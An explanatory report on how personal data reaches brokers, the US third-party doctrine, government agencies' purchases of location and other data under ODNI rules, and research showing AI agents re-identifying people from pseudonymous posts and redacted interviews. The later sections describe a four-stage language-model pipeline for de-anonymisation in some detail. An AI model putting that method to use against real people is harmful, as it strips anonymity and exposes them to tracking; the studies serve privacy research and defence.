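# AI agents and the legal status of purchased and scraped personal data

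## How does personal data come to be for sale, and what is the third-party doctrine?

Companies collect and trade records about most people who live in the United States, including where their phones travel, what they buy, which websites they read and where they used to live. A data broker is a company that collects or buys such records and sells them, usually without dealing with the people in them. Brokers' customers include advertisers, employers, political campaigns and government agencies.

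Police generally need a warrant to read the papers in a person's desk. But under the third-party doctrine, which US courts have applied for about fifty years, people generally have no constitutional protection for information they voluntarily gave to someone else, such as a bank. Government agencies now extend that reasoning to data they buy. AI agents, software systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now find, buy, copy and combine personal records for whoever runs them. The judges who created the doctrine did not consider the data market or AI agents, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies. Much of that disagreement depends on how the data comes to be sold and on the reasons the judges gave for the doctrine.

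### From a phone app to a buyer

Suppose a nurse in Georgia installs a free weather app and lets it read her phone's location. More than nine in ten Americans own a smartphone, and many ordinary apps request its location. Justice Elena Kagan listed some of them in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a decision about police access to phone location records: maps, weather, fitness and fast-food apps, and ride-sharing apps, which often keep tracking when nobody is using them. The nurse's location can leave her weather app by two routes.

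Some personal data comes to be for sale through software development kits, ready-made bundles of code that app developers often add from other companies. Data brokers pay developers to include the brokers' own kits, which run out of the user's sight. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, a 2026 article in *Criminal Legal News* that draws on government documents and research by privacy groups, reports that such a kit can collect location whenever the app has permission to read it, in some cases while the app is closed. Some brokers have had kits inside hundreds of apps at once.

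The other route is advertising. When the app has space for an advertisement, it sends a request to an exchange, which runs an automated auction lasting milliseconds. The exchange broadcasts a description of the phone to many bidders at once so they can judge what the space is worth. According to Resch, the description may include GPS coordinates, the phone's internet address, details of the device, the name of the app, and an advertising identifier, a string of characters that lets advertisers recognise the same phone again. The winning bidder shows the nurse an advertisement, but the losing bidders have received the description too. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, have pointed to expert warnings that few if any technical controls stop the losing bidders from keeping it.

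The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla, a Georgia data broker, kept data from ad auctions it had lost, although the exchanges prohibited any use of that data outside advertising. MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* reports that, according to the complaint, 60% of the company's location data between 2018 and June 2020 came from the auctions. Mobilewalla settled, so no judge has tested the allegations. The FTC's final order forbids the company to collect auction data except to take part in auctions. This was the first time the agency had called collecting it for other purposes unfair, and the order binds only Mobilewalla.

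The data broker Mobilewalla collects nothing from consumers directly. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), it buys location data and phone numbers from other brokers, with some of the numbers in plain form and some hashed. Hashing turns a number into a scrambled string. The same number always produces the same string, so two companies can match their records without exchanging the numbers. Simple hashing offers little protection, because a computer can hash every possible ten-digit number and look for the match.

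Aggregators, further along the chain, combine many suppliers' data into one product. According to Resch, the FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics, one of the larger aggregators, bought data from suppliers who had bought it from other suppliers, the advertising market or apps. Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel described a flow of billions of location signals a day. Gravy sold mainly to commercial customers, while Venntel became a main supplier to federal agencies.

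So the nurse's record may change hands four or five times before anyone uses it. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* lists advertising, political campaigning and government purposes among the uses of the company's products. It also alleges that Mobilewalla built a custom audience of pregnant women and young mothers and tried to track union organizers. MediaPost quotes the allegation that Mobilewalla drew a geofence, a virtual boundary on a map, around employees' homes and certain health centres so that a client could poach nurses for a competitor. The FTC said when it announced the case that consumers often had no idea Mobilewalla held their data.

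### Public records, people-search sites and scraping

Much of the data for sale comes from sources other than phones. Government offices publish property deeds, court filings and, in many states, voter rolls, and brokers copy them in bulk. People-search sites combine those records with old directories and marketing lists. A customer types in a name and, for a few dollars, gets that person's addresses, phone numbers and likely relatives. Companies also sell records about their own customers. The major US airlines own a data broker, and *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a briefing by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes its sale of domestic flight records with passengers' names, full itineraries and financial details.

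Scraping is the automated copying of information from web pages. A program loads one profile after another on a social network or an employer's staff page, picks out the name, job, town and photograph, and writes them into a table. Nobody pays for the data at this stage. The people it describes published it, but often for a narrower audience than the one that ends up with it.

Joining means matching records about the same person across separate datasets. It requires a detail the datasets share, such as a phone number, email address, home address or advertising identifier. The nurse's location trail doesn't include her name, but it shows where her phone spends most nights, and a deed or people-search listing for that address may include her name.

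Some federal statutes cover particular industries or kinds of record, EPIC notes, but none generally governs the commercial pooling of personal data or its sale to agencies. A gap in one of these statutes helps explain why brokers matter so much to government buyers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies, but it does not cover digital brokers, which barely existed when Congress wrote it. As the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* explains, a phone company can therefore sell data to a broker, and the broker can sell the same data to an agency. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University that is campaigning to end such purchases, calls this laundering. The text of the Act lets a provider disclose customer records, though not the contents of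 messages, to anyone other than a government body.

### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Officers generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate to conduct a search. To get one, they must swear to facts that show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime, and specify the place they want to search and the things they are looking for. The amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a person with a complaint against a data broker has to rely on other law.

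If a government act is not a search or seizure, the Fourth Amendment does not require officers to have a warrant, probable cause or any other justification for it. Until the 1960s, what counted as a search depended mainly on property. Officers conducted a search when they physically entered a protected place, and in 1928 the Supreme Court let federal agents tap phone lines because they had attached their wires in the street.

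The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded a gambler's side of his calls. An appeals court found no violation because nobody had entered the booth. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and that a caller who shuts the door and pays the toll may assume his words are private. The government argued that its agents already had strong evidence and recorded only the suspect. The majority accepted this but still ruled against the government, because the agents had limited the surveillance themselves instead of having a judge set the limits beforehand.

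Later courts took their test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion in the case. He asked whether the person had shown an actual expectation of privacy, and whether society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Lawyers shorten this to a "reasonable expectation of privacy". The majority also wrote that what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", even in his own home, has no protection, and this proved just as important for company records.

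### Miller's bank and Smith's telephone

In December 1972 a deputy sheriff in Georgia stopped a van carrying distillery parts. Three weeks later, firemen at a warehouse fire found a 7,500-gallon still and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller, among others, and took subpoenas (written orders to produce documents) to the presidents of his two banks. A court clerk had issued the forms in blank, and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. The banks handed over copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. At trial, prosecutors used the cheques to show that he had rented the van and bought radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe.

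Miller asked the courts to exclude the records because the subpoenas were defective. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the defects did not matter because he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that these were the banks' business records, which Miller neither owned nor possessed. Even the original cheques were commercial instruments rather than confidential communications, and the records contained only information that Miller had "voluntarily conveyed to the banks" and that their employees saw in the ordinary course of business. Powell added that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass the information to the government, even if he gave it for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential. Miller had also pointed out that a 1970 statute required banks to keep such records, but the majority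 held that this did not change the result.

Two footnotes in the opinion are relevant to data purchases. Powell observed that the government had used narrowly directed subpoenas and had not made a wide-ranging inquiry into intimate matters at its own discretion. He also distinguished a California case in which police had simply asked a bank for a customer's statements, because Miller's banks had responded to legal process. Like the California police, an agency that buys data uses no legal process. But Powell also said that Miller's interest in the records did not depend on whether the subpoenas were valid, so the footnotes can be argued either way.

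The second case began with a robbery in Baltimore in March 1976. The victim, Patricia McDonough, described the robber and his 1975 Monte Carlo to the police, then began getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Officers spotted the car near her home and traced the plate to Michael Lee Smith. The next day, the police asked the telephone company, without a warrant, to attach a pen register to Smith's line at its offices. A pen register records the numbers a phone dials and nothing else. It recorded a call to McDonough that same day. Officers used that record to get a warrant to search Smith's home, where they found a phone book with a page turned down at her name.

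In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that using a pen register to record the numbers Smith dialled was not a search. Justice Harry Blackmun doubted that callers expect these numbers to stay secret, because they know the phone company needs them to connect calls and they see long-distance calls itemised on their bills. He added that even if Smith did expect secrecy, the expectation was not reasonable, because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company and accepted the risk that it would tell the police.

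Smith replied that a human operator might remember any number, but switching equipment records only what the company tells it to, and the company did not usually record local calls. Blackmun answered that the company had the means to record them and was free to do so. He viewed the equipment as the modern counterpart of the operator, and the Court would not change the constitutional result "because the telephone company has decided to automate."

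### Four premises

Miller and Smith rest on three premises about the person and the records. Later judges pointed to a fourth condition that neither opinion mentions. All four are numbered below for reference.

1. The disclosure was voluntary. Miller chose to bank and Smith chose to dial. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Miller*, adopted a California court's reply that having a bank account is "not entirely volitional", since nobody can take part in modern economic life without one. Justice Thurgood Marshall made the same complaint about telephones in *Smith*.

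2. The person accepted the risk that the recipient would pass the information on. The idea comes from cases about informers, in which a suspect confided in someone who turned out to be working for the police. Marshall objected that those suspects had at least picked their confidants. He added that if risk settles the matter, the government can shrink the amendment by announcement: it need only declare that it will read a random sample of the mail, and everyone who posts a letter has accepted the risk. Blackmun conceded part of this in a footnote. If the government announced on national television that it would enter homes without warrants, he wrote, courts would have to ask what people ought to be able to expect.

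3. The records revealed little. In *Miller* the cheques were "not confidential communications". In *Smith* the majority stressed the pen register's "limited capabilities", since it did not pick up the conversation, identify the speakers or even show whether anyone had answered. Neither opinion makes this a formal condition of the doctrine, and the dissenters thought it wrong on the facts. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a list of the numbers someone has called could easily expose the most intimate details of a life, and the California court whose opinion Brennan quoted called bank records "a virtual current biography".

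4. Watching many people was expensive. This one is a fact about police work, which judges began to treat as legally important only after it had stopped being true. The occasion was the Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which agents had fixed a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Four weeks of constant surveillance would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important case could justify the cost. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that cheap, secret tracking escapes the ordinary checks on police abuse, namely limited budgets and public hostility.

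Sotomayor went further in *Jones*, suggesting that the Court might need to reconsider the third-party doctrine, which she called "ill suited to the digital age". The Court has not overruled *Miller* or *Smith*, but it declined to apply them to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie*.

### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment account. The user states a goal. The model writes out an action, such as a search query or a click on a link, and ordinary software performs it and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task as complete, gets stuck or needs the user's approval.

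This is enough for an agent to handle personal data much as a human researcher would. Suppose a landlord wants a former tenant's current address. An agent could search the web and the county's property records, buy a report from a people-search site, copy a few public profiles that seem to belong to the tenant, and compare employers and towns to see which profile matches the report. In one task, it would have searched for, bought, scraped and combined personal data. The example leaves open whether the agent's developer would let it finish and whether the landlord could lawfully use it this way.

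Consumers can already buy access to AI agents that spend money. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers. It could browse websites, fill in forms and place orders, and OpenAI designed it to ask the user's permission before buying anything. A people-search report costs a few dollars at an ordinary online checkout. Bulk location data is harder to get. Government agencies get Venntel's under contract, and an agent would have to reach it through an account that its operator already holds.

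## What personal data do government agencies buy, and under what rules?

US agencies buy phone location data, records of internet traffic, and databases that combine personal records from many sources. Contracts or signed letters document some of these purchases, but others appear only in press reports that no agency has confirmed. The intelligence agencies now have written rules for buying data, and in September 2026 they published their first report on how they use the data they buy. Federal law enforcement agencies have published nothing comparable.

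### Phone location data

In March 2026, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told the Senate that it buys location data. Three years earlier, then-director Christopher Wray had told senators that the bureau had bought such data for a pilot project but, to his knowledge, no longer did.

The military was buying location data well before that. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a July 2026 Just Security article by a Brennan Center author, cites a 2020 Motherboard report that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and from other consumer apps with millions of American users.

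According to *SpyLedger procurement and oversight*, a public index of official records, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said in a January 2021 memo that it was funding another agency's purchases of smartphone location data from around the world. DIA separated out the data points inside the United States, and its staff needed special approval to look at them. DIA did not name the other agency or the seller.

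The Department of Homeland Security's purchases of personal data are the best documented, because its inspector general audited them. From December 2018 to 19 September 2023, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) evaluated commercial phone location data. Nine days later, the inspector general issued an audit of CBP, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The auditors found that all three had bought and used the data without following the department's privacy policies. CBP later wrote that it had stopped collecting new data from vendors but was still using what it held. The auditors also recommended a department-wide policy, and the official tracker still listed that recommendation as open in September 2026.

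In June 2026 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) told lawmakers that it had decided to end its contract for Webloc, a phone location product from the surveillance company Penlink, according to the office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has pursued the issue of government data purchases for years. The ATF also promised to look for advertising data in its contracts with other vendors, Wyden's office said. As of September, *SpyLedger* had found no contract amendment confirming the decision to end the Webloc contract.

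ICE is also a Penlink customer. In September 2025 it signed a one-year purchase order for two of the company's other products, Cobweb and Tangles, to gather open-source information for criminal investigations. A year later it had committed $2,284,750 to the order. The order does not mention Webloc, and lawmakers relied on press reports for the claim that ICE had bought it when they asked the inspector general in March 2026 to investigate the agency's purchases of location data. The order proves that ICE bought licences, but not how its agents used them.

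### Internet traffic and databases of people

In December 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that it buys netflow records. These show which computers exchanged data, when, and how much, but not what the messages contained. Some of the records the NSA bought covered traffic between computers that were both in the United States. The agency denied buying location data from phones "known to be used in the United States" or from cars known to be there. That wording does not cover phones whose location the agency has not established.

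Just Security cites reports that several branches of the armed forces bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. In some cases, the records reportedly include people's browsing history and even the contents of their communications. The NSA did not confirm either of these details in its letter, so its admission is not evidence that the military bought such data.

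Agencies also buy databases about named people. Thomson Reuters sells investigators CLEAR, which gathers public and commercial records about a person into one searchable profile. Wilkinson (2026) reported in the trade publication FedScoop that ICE awarded the company a surveillance contract in September 2026 (*ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*). She traced it to an initial contract awarded six years earlier, which she described as a critical building block of the department's present surveillance system.

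### Why the agencies say they buy

US intelligence agencies buy personal data that companies also sell to businesses, non-profits, foreign adversaries and transnational organisations. In its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, says that these purchases are lawful and that the data often has "critical intelligence value". ODNI describes the existing legal regime as protective of privacy, but acknowledges that the growing supply of sensitive data calls for clearer rules.

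If a foreign intelligence service can buy data on the movements of American soldiers, US agencies have good reason to learn what is for sale, and they can hardly do that without looking at some of the data. But this is a stronger reason to sample and study the data than to keep it and search it for individuals.

Government agencies can buy data that other customers cannot. ODNI's *Commercially Available Information*, the office's public page on the subject, defines commercially available information (CAI) as data of a type that companies customarily sell to the public or to non-government buyers, along with data that companies supply "for exclusive government use". Some agencies also have powers that other customers lack, such as the power to arrest or deport people or put them on a watchlist.

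Agencies also argue that the Supreme Court's limits on demanding location data from companies do not apply when an agency buys the data. A later section examines that argument.

### From not knowing to counting

In 2021 the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, gave a group of senior advisers 90 days to study intelligence agencies' purchases of data. According to the January 2022 letter that opens their report (ODNI, 2022), she asked them to describe the role of bought data in intelligence work, consider the existing privacy protections, and recommend how and when agencies should collect such data. ODNI declassified the report in June 2023.

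The advisers found that the agencies were collecting more and more commercial data, including sensitive data such as location. But according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases*, the intelligence community did not know how much data it was collecting, what types it was collecting, or what its agencies were doing with it. The agencies had no shared position on *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision on phone location records, and individual agencies read it narrowly enough to keep buying data. In a statement from his office, Senator Wyden concluded that ODNI did not even know which intelligence agencies were buying Americans' data.

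That was a failure of both record-keeping and privacy. An office that does not know what data its agencies hold cannot check whether they use it properly, and Congress cannot ask about a dataset it has never heard of. ODNI accepted the advisers' recommendations and in May 2024 published a framework for buying and handling the data. Its *Commercially Available Information Fact Sheet* (2024) also mentions guidance for cataloguing the data.

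The first public report followed in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes it as short. It restates the framework and adds new statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, some of the ways they use it, and some of what they spend. Four years earlier, the agencies did not know what data they held.

The counts cover only *sensitive* commercial data, and each agency decides for itself which of its datasets are sensitive. A lower figure in the next report might mean that agencies had bought less, or that they had classified fewer purchases as sensitive. The report also covers only intelligence agencies, and Sherman argues that Congress should require federal law enforcement to disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data.

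### The internal rules

The oldest of these rules is Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. It sets out what each intelligence agency may do and requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when they collect, keep or share information about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. The order lets agencies collect publicly available information, among other kinds. ODNI's policy defines "publicly available" to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase", so a dataset can qualify even if the people in it have never heard of the seller.

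ODNI's May 2024 framework added rules specific to purchased data. In December 2024, Director Avril Haines signed a policy memorandum that replaced it, and ODNI made a technical amendment in February 2025. The memorandum applies in addition to the Attorney General's procedures, which prevail where they are stricter.

ODNI's policy on commercially available data binds only the intelligence agencies. ODNI sent it to Homeland Security's intelligence office and the Coast Guard, but not to ICE, CBP, the Secret Service or ATF. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration received it through their intelligence chiefs. If one of their purchases serves both intelligence and ordinary police work, they must follow the policy only as far as practicable. Most documented law enforcement purchases therefore fall outside the most detailed rules that exist.

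#### Who decides what is sensitive

Some of the policy's principles apply to all commercial data. For example, an agency may not buy data to disadvantage people because of their race or religion, or to take adverse action against someone "based solely on" the exercise of constitutional rights. Because of the word "solely", an agency could still take adverse action if it gave another reason as well.

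The stricter requirements apply only to "Sensitive CAI", which must meet two conditions. First, the agency must get the data through a commercial transaction, or through a free trial of something that normally costs money. Second, the agency must know or reasonably expect that the data contains at least one of these:

- a substantial volume of information that identifies US persons
- more than a minimal volume of data on traceable Americans' race, politics, religion, sexual orientation, health, finances or similar matters
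- more than a minimal volume of data on activities that, over an extended period, show a pattern of life, reveal someone's associations, or help predict what they will do.

Because of the first condition, data that an agency itself scrapes from the web is not "Sensitive CAI", whatever it contains. The policy also excludes published works, public records and similar databases, even when the agency pays for a subscription. An agency might argue that this exclusion covers a people-search product made largely from property deeds and court filings. Samples used to evaluate a purchase are also exempt, as is data for research and development if the agency notifies ODNI beforehand and a review board oversees the work.

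Each agency applies these tests to its own purchases. Just Security rightly objects that this lets the agency decide what counts as a "substantial" volume or a "pattern of life". It also objects that the rules don't name even location tracking as sensitive, which is a little too strong as a criticism of the replacement policy. That policy's appendix treats a phone's location "over an extended period of time" as identifying information if someone could match it to a person. But this wording predates *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court protected even short stretches of location history, and a dataset covering a single afternoon could fall outside the appendix's example.

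As a check on inconsistent labels, if an agency has not classified data as sensitive but knows that another agency has done so for the same or similar data, it must explain the difference in its annual report to ODNI.

#### Before and after the purchase

Before buying sensitive data, an agency must identify a mission or administrative need, and its lawyers must confirm that it has legal authority. It must then assess the data's sensitivity, the privacy risks, and whether the data would still be useful after filtering or masking. It must make a reasonable effort to find out where the data originally came from, check its quality, and consider security, including the risk that the vendor will see or reuse the agency's search terms. Finally, it must decide whether the value of the data likely outweighs the remaining risks.

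The head of the agency, or a senior official with delegated authority, approves the purchase and documents the reasons. In an emergency, the agency can buy first and do the analysis promptly afterwards. The policy never requires approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

These duties are real but flexible. Tracing a dataset to its source, for instance, might mean working back through a chain of brokers, and the policy requires only a reasonable effort, as far as secrecy allows. It also allows one agency to rely on another's assessment of the same data, which saves work but could spread a mistake from one agency to the other.

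Once an agency has the data, it must store the data on an authorised system, document the source, purpose and volume, periodically review whether to keep it, and report each year to ODNI. ODNI reports to Congress annually and to the public every two years.

The safeguards that would most directly limit searches are optional. An agency that finds it needs extra safeguards must adopt "one or more measures, such as" those the policy lists. The list covers limits on who can see the data, audits of searches, written justification and senior approval for searches aimed at Americans, senior approval for data mining, legal review before sharing, masking of names, and deletion of irrelevant results about Americans. It ends with "additional protective measures or training", so, read literally, the policy would let an agency adopt only extra training.

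An agency could therefore comply with the policy and still let analysts search a purchased dataset for a named American without a supervisor's approval, unless the Attorney General's procedures for that agency prohibited it. Some agencies impose tighter controls, as DIA did with U.S. location data in 2021, but DIA chose those controls itself and a later director could change them.

Stores of purchased records also pose a security risk because they are attractive to other governments. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CIA and ODNI confirmed a breach of an unclassified open-source intelligence system. Such systems may or may not hold purchased data.

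### AI tools on bought data

Agencies already run software that joins bought records to their own. ICE has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the data-analysis company Palantir, to link records across government and commercial databases and find connections investigators did not know about. Just Security reports that intelligence agencies were combining location, transaction and social media data on platforms such as Palantir's Gotham well before language models were available. These tools mostly match records by shared identifiers.

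There is less evidence that agencies use language models on the data they buy. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Anthropic's Claude had already been on those networks under a pilot programme, until a dispute over the limits on its use. Just Security argues that such models make bought data more dangerous, but it gives no example of an agency running one on that data. Other evidence shows that the military has bought data, but the deals do not show that it has used the models on it.

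Two documents point towards that combination without confirming it. The Intercept (2025) reported in May on contract documents for a planned ODNI portal that would give spy agencies one place to find and use commercial data, including location data from mobile advertising. In December 2024, according to MeriTalk, ODNI released a standard for using public and commercial data that also covers generative AI tools, which produce text or other content. ODNI probably expected agencies to use these tools, since it wrote rules for them, but the standard is not evidence of any particular use.

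The rules on AI have become less specific. In 2024 President Joe Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework that governed AI systems used on agencies' data, including purchased data. Just Security considered it an important step that still left agencies too much discretion. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded both documents and issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law but does not specify how agencies should ensure this. The administration scheduled a more detailed governance framework for September 2026.

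For now, the main protection for bought data is still the 2024 policy, which was written with human analysts in mind. It mentions data mining, but approval by a senior official works best when analysts run a modest number of searches. Approval would work less well for an AI agent that turned one question into thousands of queries, unless the agency required it for the whole task.

### How European services differ

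European Union law leaves national security to the member states, so the rules vary by country. The clearest contrast with the American approach is in Britain, which is outside the Union. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, its intelligence services need a warrant to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", a collection of records mostly about people of no intelligence interest. A minister issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The duty comes from holding the data, so it applies whether the service bought the dataset or obtained it covertly.

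Parliament loosened the British rules in 2024 for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The head of an intelligence service can now authorise these datasets. This brings the British rules closer to the American ones for the least private data, although a Judicial Commissioner must still approve the categories they fall into.

The Dutch debate has focused on search tools. In 2022 the oversight body CTIVD examined commercial software that the two Dutch intelligence services used to search open sources automatically. It concluded that the general legal power they relied on did not provide adequate safeguards for searches on that scale.

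## What can AI agents do with bought and scraped data that earlier tools could not?

Earlier tools join two records when both contain something a computer can compare directly, such as a phone number or a date of birth. AI agents can also match people by what the records describe, including what somebody wrote in ordinary sentences, and can then search the web to check the match. In tests by several research groups in 2026, agents correctly named between 3% and 67% of the people in the data, usually for a few dollars or less per person. The share depended heavily on how the researchers chose the people, and none of the groups tested real data from a broker.

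### Matching people without a shared column

Re-identification means working out who an unnamed record belongs to. In 2006 Netflix published its customers' film ratings, without their names, for a prize competition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the customers to people who had reviewed films publicly on IMDb. Their program compared which films each person had rated, how highly, and when. It gave more weight to obscure films, because two strangers are less likely to have rated the same one. The program returned a match if one candidate stood out clearly from the rest.

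*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Netflix method to people's careers. An attribute that *c* people share, such as a former employer, has a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so an employer shared by 9 people counts five times as much as a programming language shared by 99,999. The score for two people is the total weight of the attributes they share, divided by the total weight of all the attributes either of them has.

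This method is cheap, but it works only if the datasets share columns. Suppose the nurse in Georgia also posts on a forum under a false name. She complains about night shifts on a children's ward, asks for advice about her greyhound, and mentions a half marathon in Savannah. Her hospital's website gives her name and ward, and a running club publishes the names of the finishers. A person who read all three pages might connect them, but the pages have no shared columns for a program to match.

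Lermen and colleagues used language models (LLMs) to automate that kind of reading in four stages:

1. *Extract.* A model summarises what a person's posts reveal, such as their job, region and interests.
2. *Search.* A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a computer can quickly compare one summary with tens of thousands of others and keep the closest.
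3. *Reason.* A more capable model compares the closest candidates with the original summary and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. *Calibrate.* The program scores its confidence in each match and discards those below a chosen level. A higher level produces fewer names, but more of them are right.

Agents can also do the older kind of matching, though the gain is smaller. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix exercise with pools of 1,000 customers. They gave agents a few ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, and asked in plain language which customer had made them. With two ratings, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right customer 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for an agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, both agents and the original method were right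 at least 97% of the time.

### How much information singles a person out

Information theory measures clues in bits, and one bit halves a list of candidates. The United States has about 270 million adults. Halving that number 28 times leaves about one person, so singling out one adult takes about 28 bits.

A fact provides more bits when it is true of fewer people. The country has about 33,000 postcode (ZIP code) areas, so knowing someone's area provides about 15 bits. Adults' birth dates cover roughly 80 years, or 29,000 days, so a birth date also provides about 15. Sex provides 1. Together the three facts provide about 31 bits, three more than needed.

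This calculation assumes that people are spread evenly across postcodes and birth dates, and that the facts are independent of one another. There would then be about seven combinations for every adult. Some people would still share one by chance, and about 87% of adults would have one to themselves. In reality, some postcode areas have a few dozen residents and others more than 100,000, and few living people were born in 1930. So the same three facts identify some people easily and leave others in a small group. Latanya Sweeney's estimate for the whole US population, which Lermen and colleagues cite, is also 87%, partly by coincidence.

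Facts in ordinary sentences provide bits in the same way. A fact that is true of one adult in a thousand provides about ten bits, so three such facts are enough to single someone out if they are unrelated. Real facts overlap, so together they provide fewer bits. A nurse on a children's ward probably lives near a children's hospital, so learning her town adds less than it would if we didn't know her job. Older tools could use only the bits in matching columns, while a language model can also use those in forum posts, reviews and staff biographies.

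Finding someone on a shorter list takes fewer bits of information. Choosing one account from 89,000 takes about 16 bits. Experiments that supply a list of candidates are therefore easier, in this respect, than those that require an agent to search the whole web.

### Accounts under false names

Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent identified 52% and 25%.

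In a second test, the researchers used the four stages to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence level set so that 99% of matches were right, the system found 45% of these people, while the adapted Netflix method found 0.1%.

The researchers also varied the number of candidate accounts. When the system was set so that 90% of its matches were right, it found 68% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. The share found fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the pool. Extending that trend to a million accounts gives about 45%, but the researchers have not tested a pool of that size.

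The researchers acknowledge that their results may overstate success against people who are hiding, since people who link an account to their real name are not. In another test, success depended heavily on how much people disclosed. The researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' posts into two profiles, one from a large film forum and one from smaller ones, and tried to match the halves using only the users' opinions of films. At the setting where 90% of matches were right, they found 8.5% of users. The figure was 3% for users who had discussed just one film in both places and 48% for those who had discussed ten or more.

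Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, found a similar spread in how often people could be recognised from what they type to chatbots. They tested whether an AI company could recognise a former customer who had switched to a service that hides users' identities. They compared embeddings of old and new conversations and recognised 50% to 75% of a group of about 30 programmers, but at most about 10% of people in groups of 500 to 1,500 general users. At those settings, the method also mistook up to 10% of strangers for known customers. The programmers' higher rate is probably due in part to their smaller group.

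### Interviews with the names removed

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some identifying details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out the 24 who had mentioned a published work, and an agent searched the web for each publication. Li confirmed six matches by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. A match identified the interviewee if the publication was a dissertation, which has a single author, but only narrowed the possibilities if it was a paper with several authors.

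Lermen and colleagues studied 33 scientists from the same set. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) and *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) later covered all 1,250 interviews.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who described past research | 9 | 27% |
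| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 professionals | 53 | 4.2% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 professionals | 43 | 3.4% |

The high percentages come from starting with the interviews that contained the most clues. The two counts for the full set differ partly because the 53 include cases where the agent narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Wen and Li reached 43 by repeating the search up to four times and keeping a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs. Anthropic has not published the true names, so nobody outside the company can say how many matches are wrong or how many people the agents missed.

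After Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

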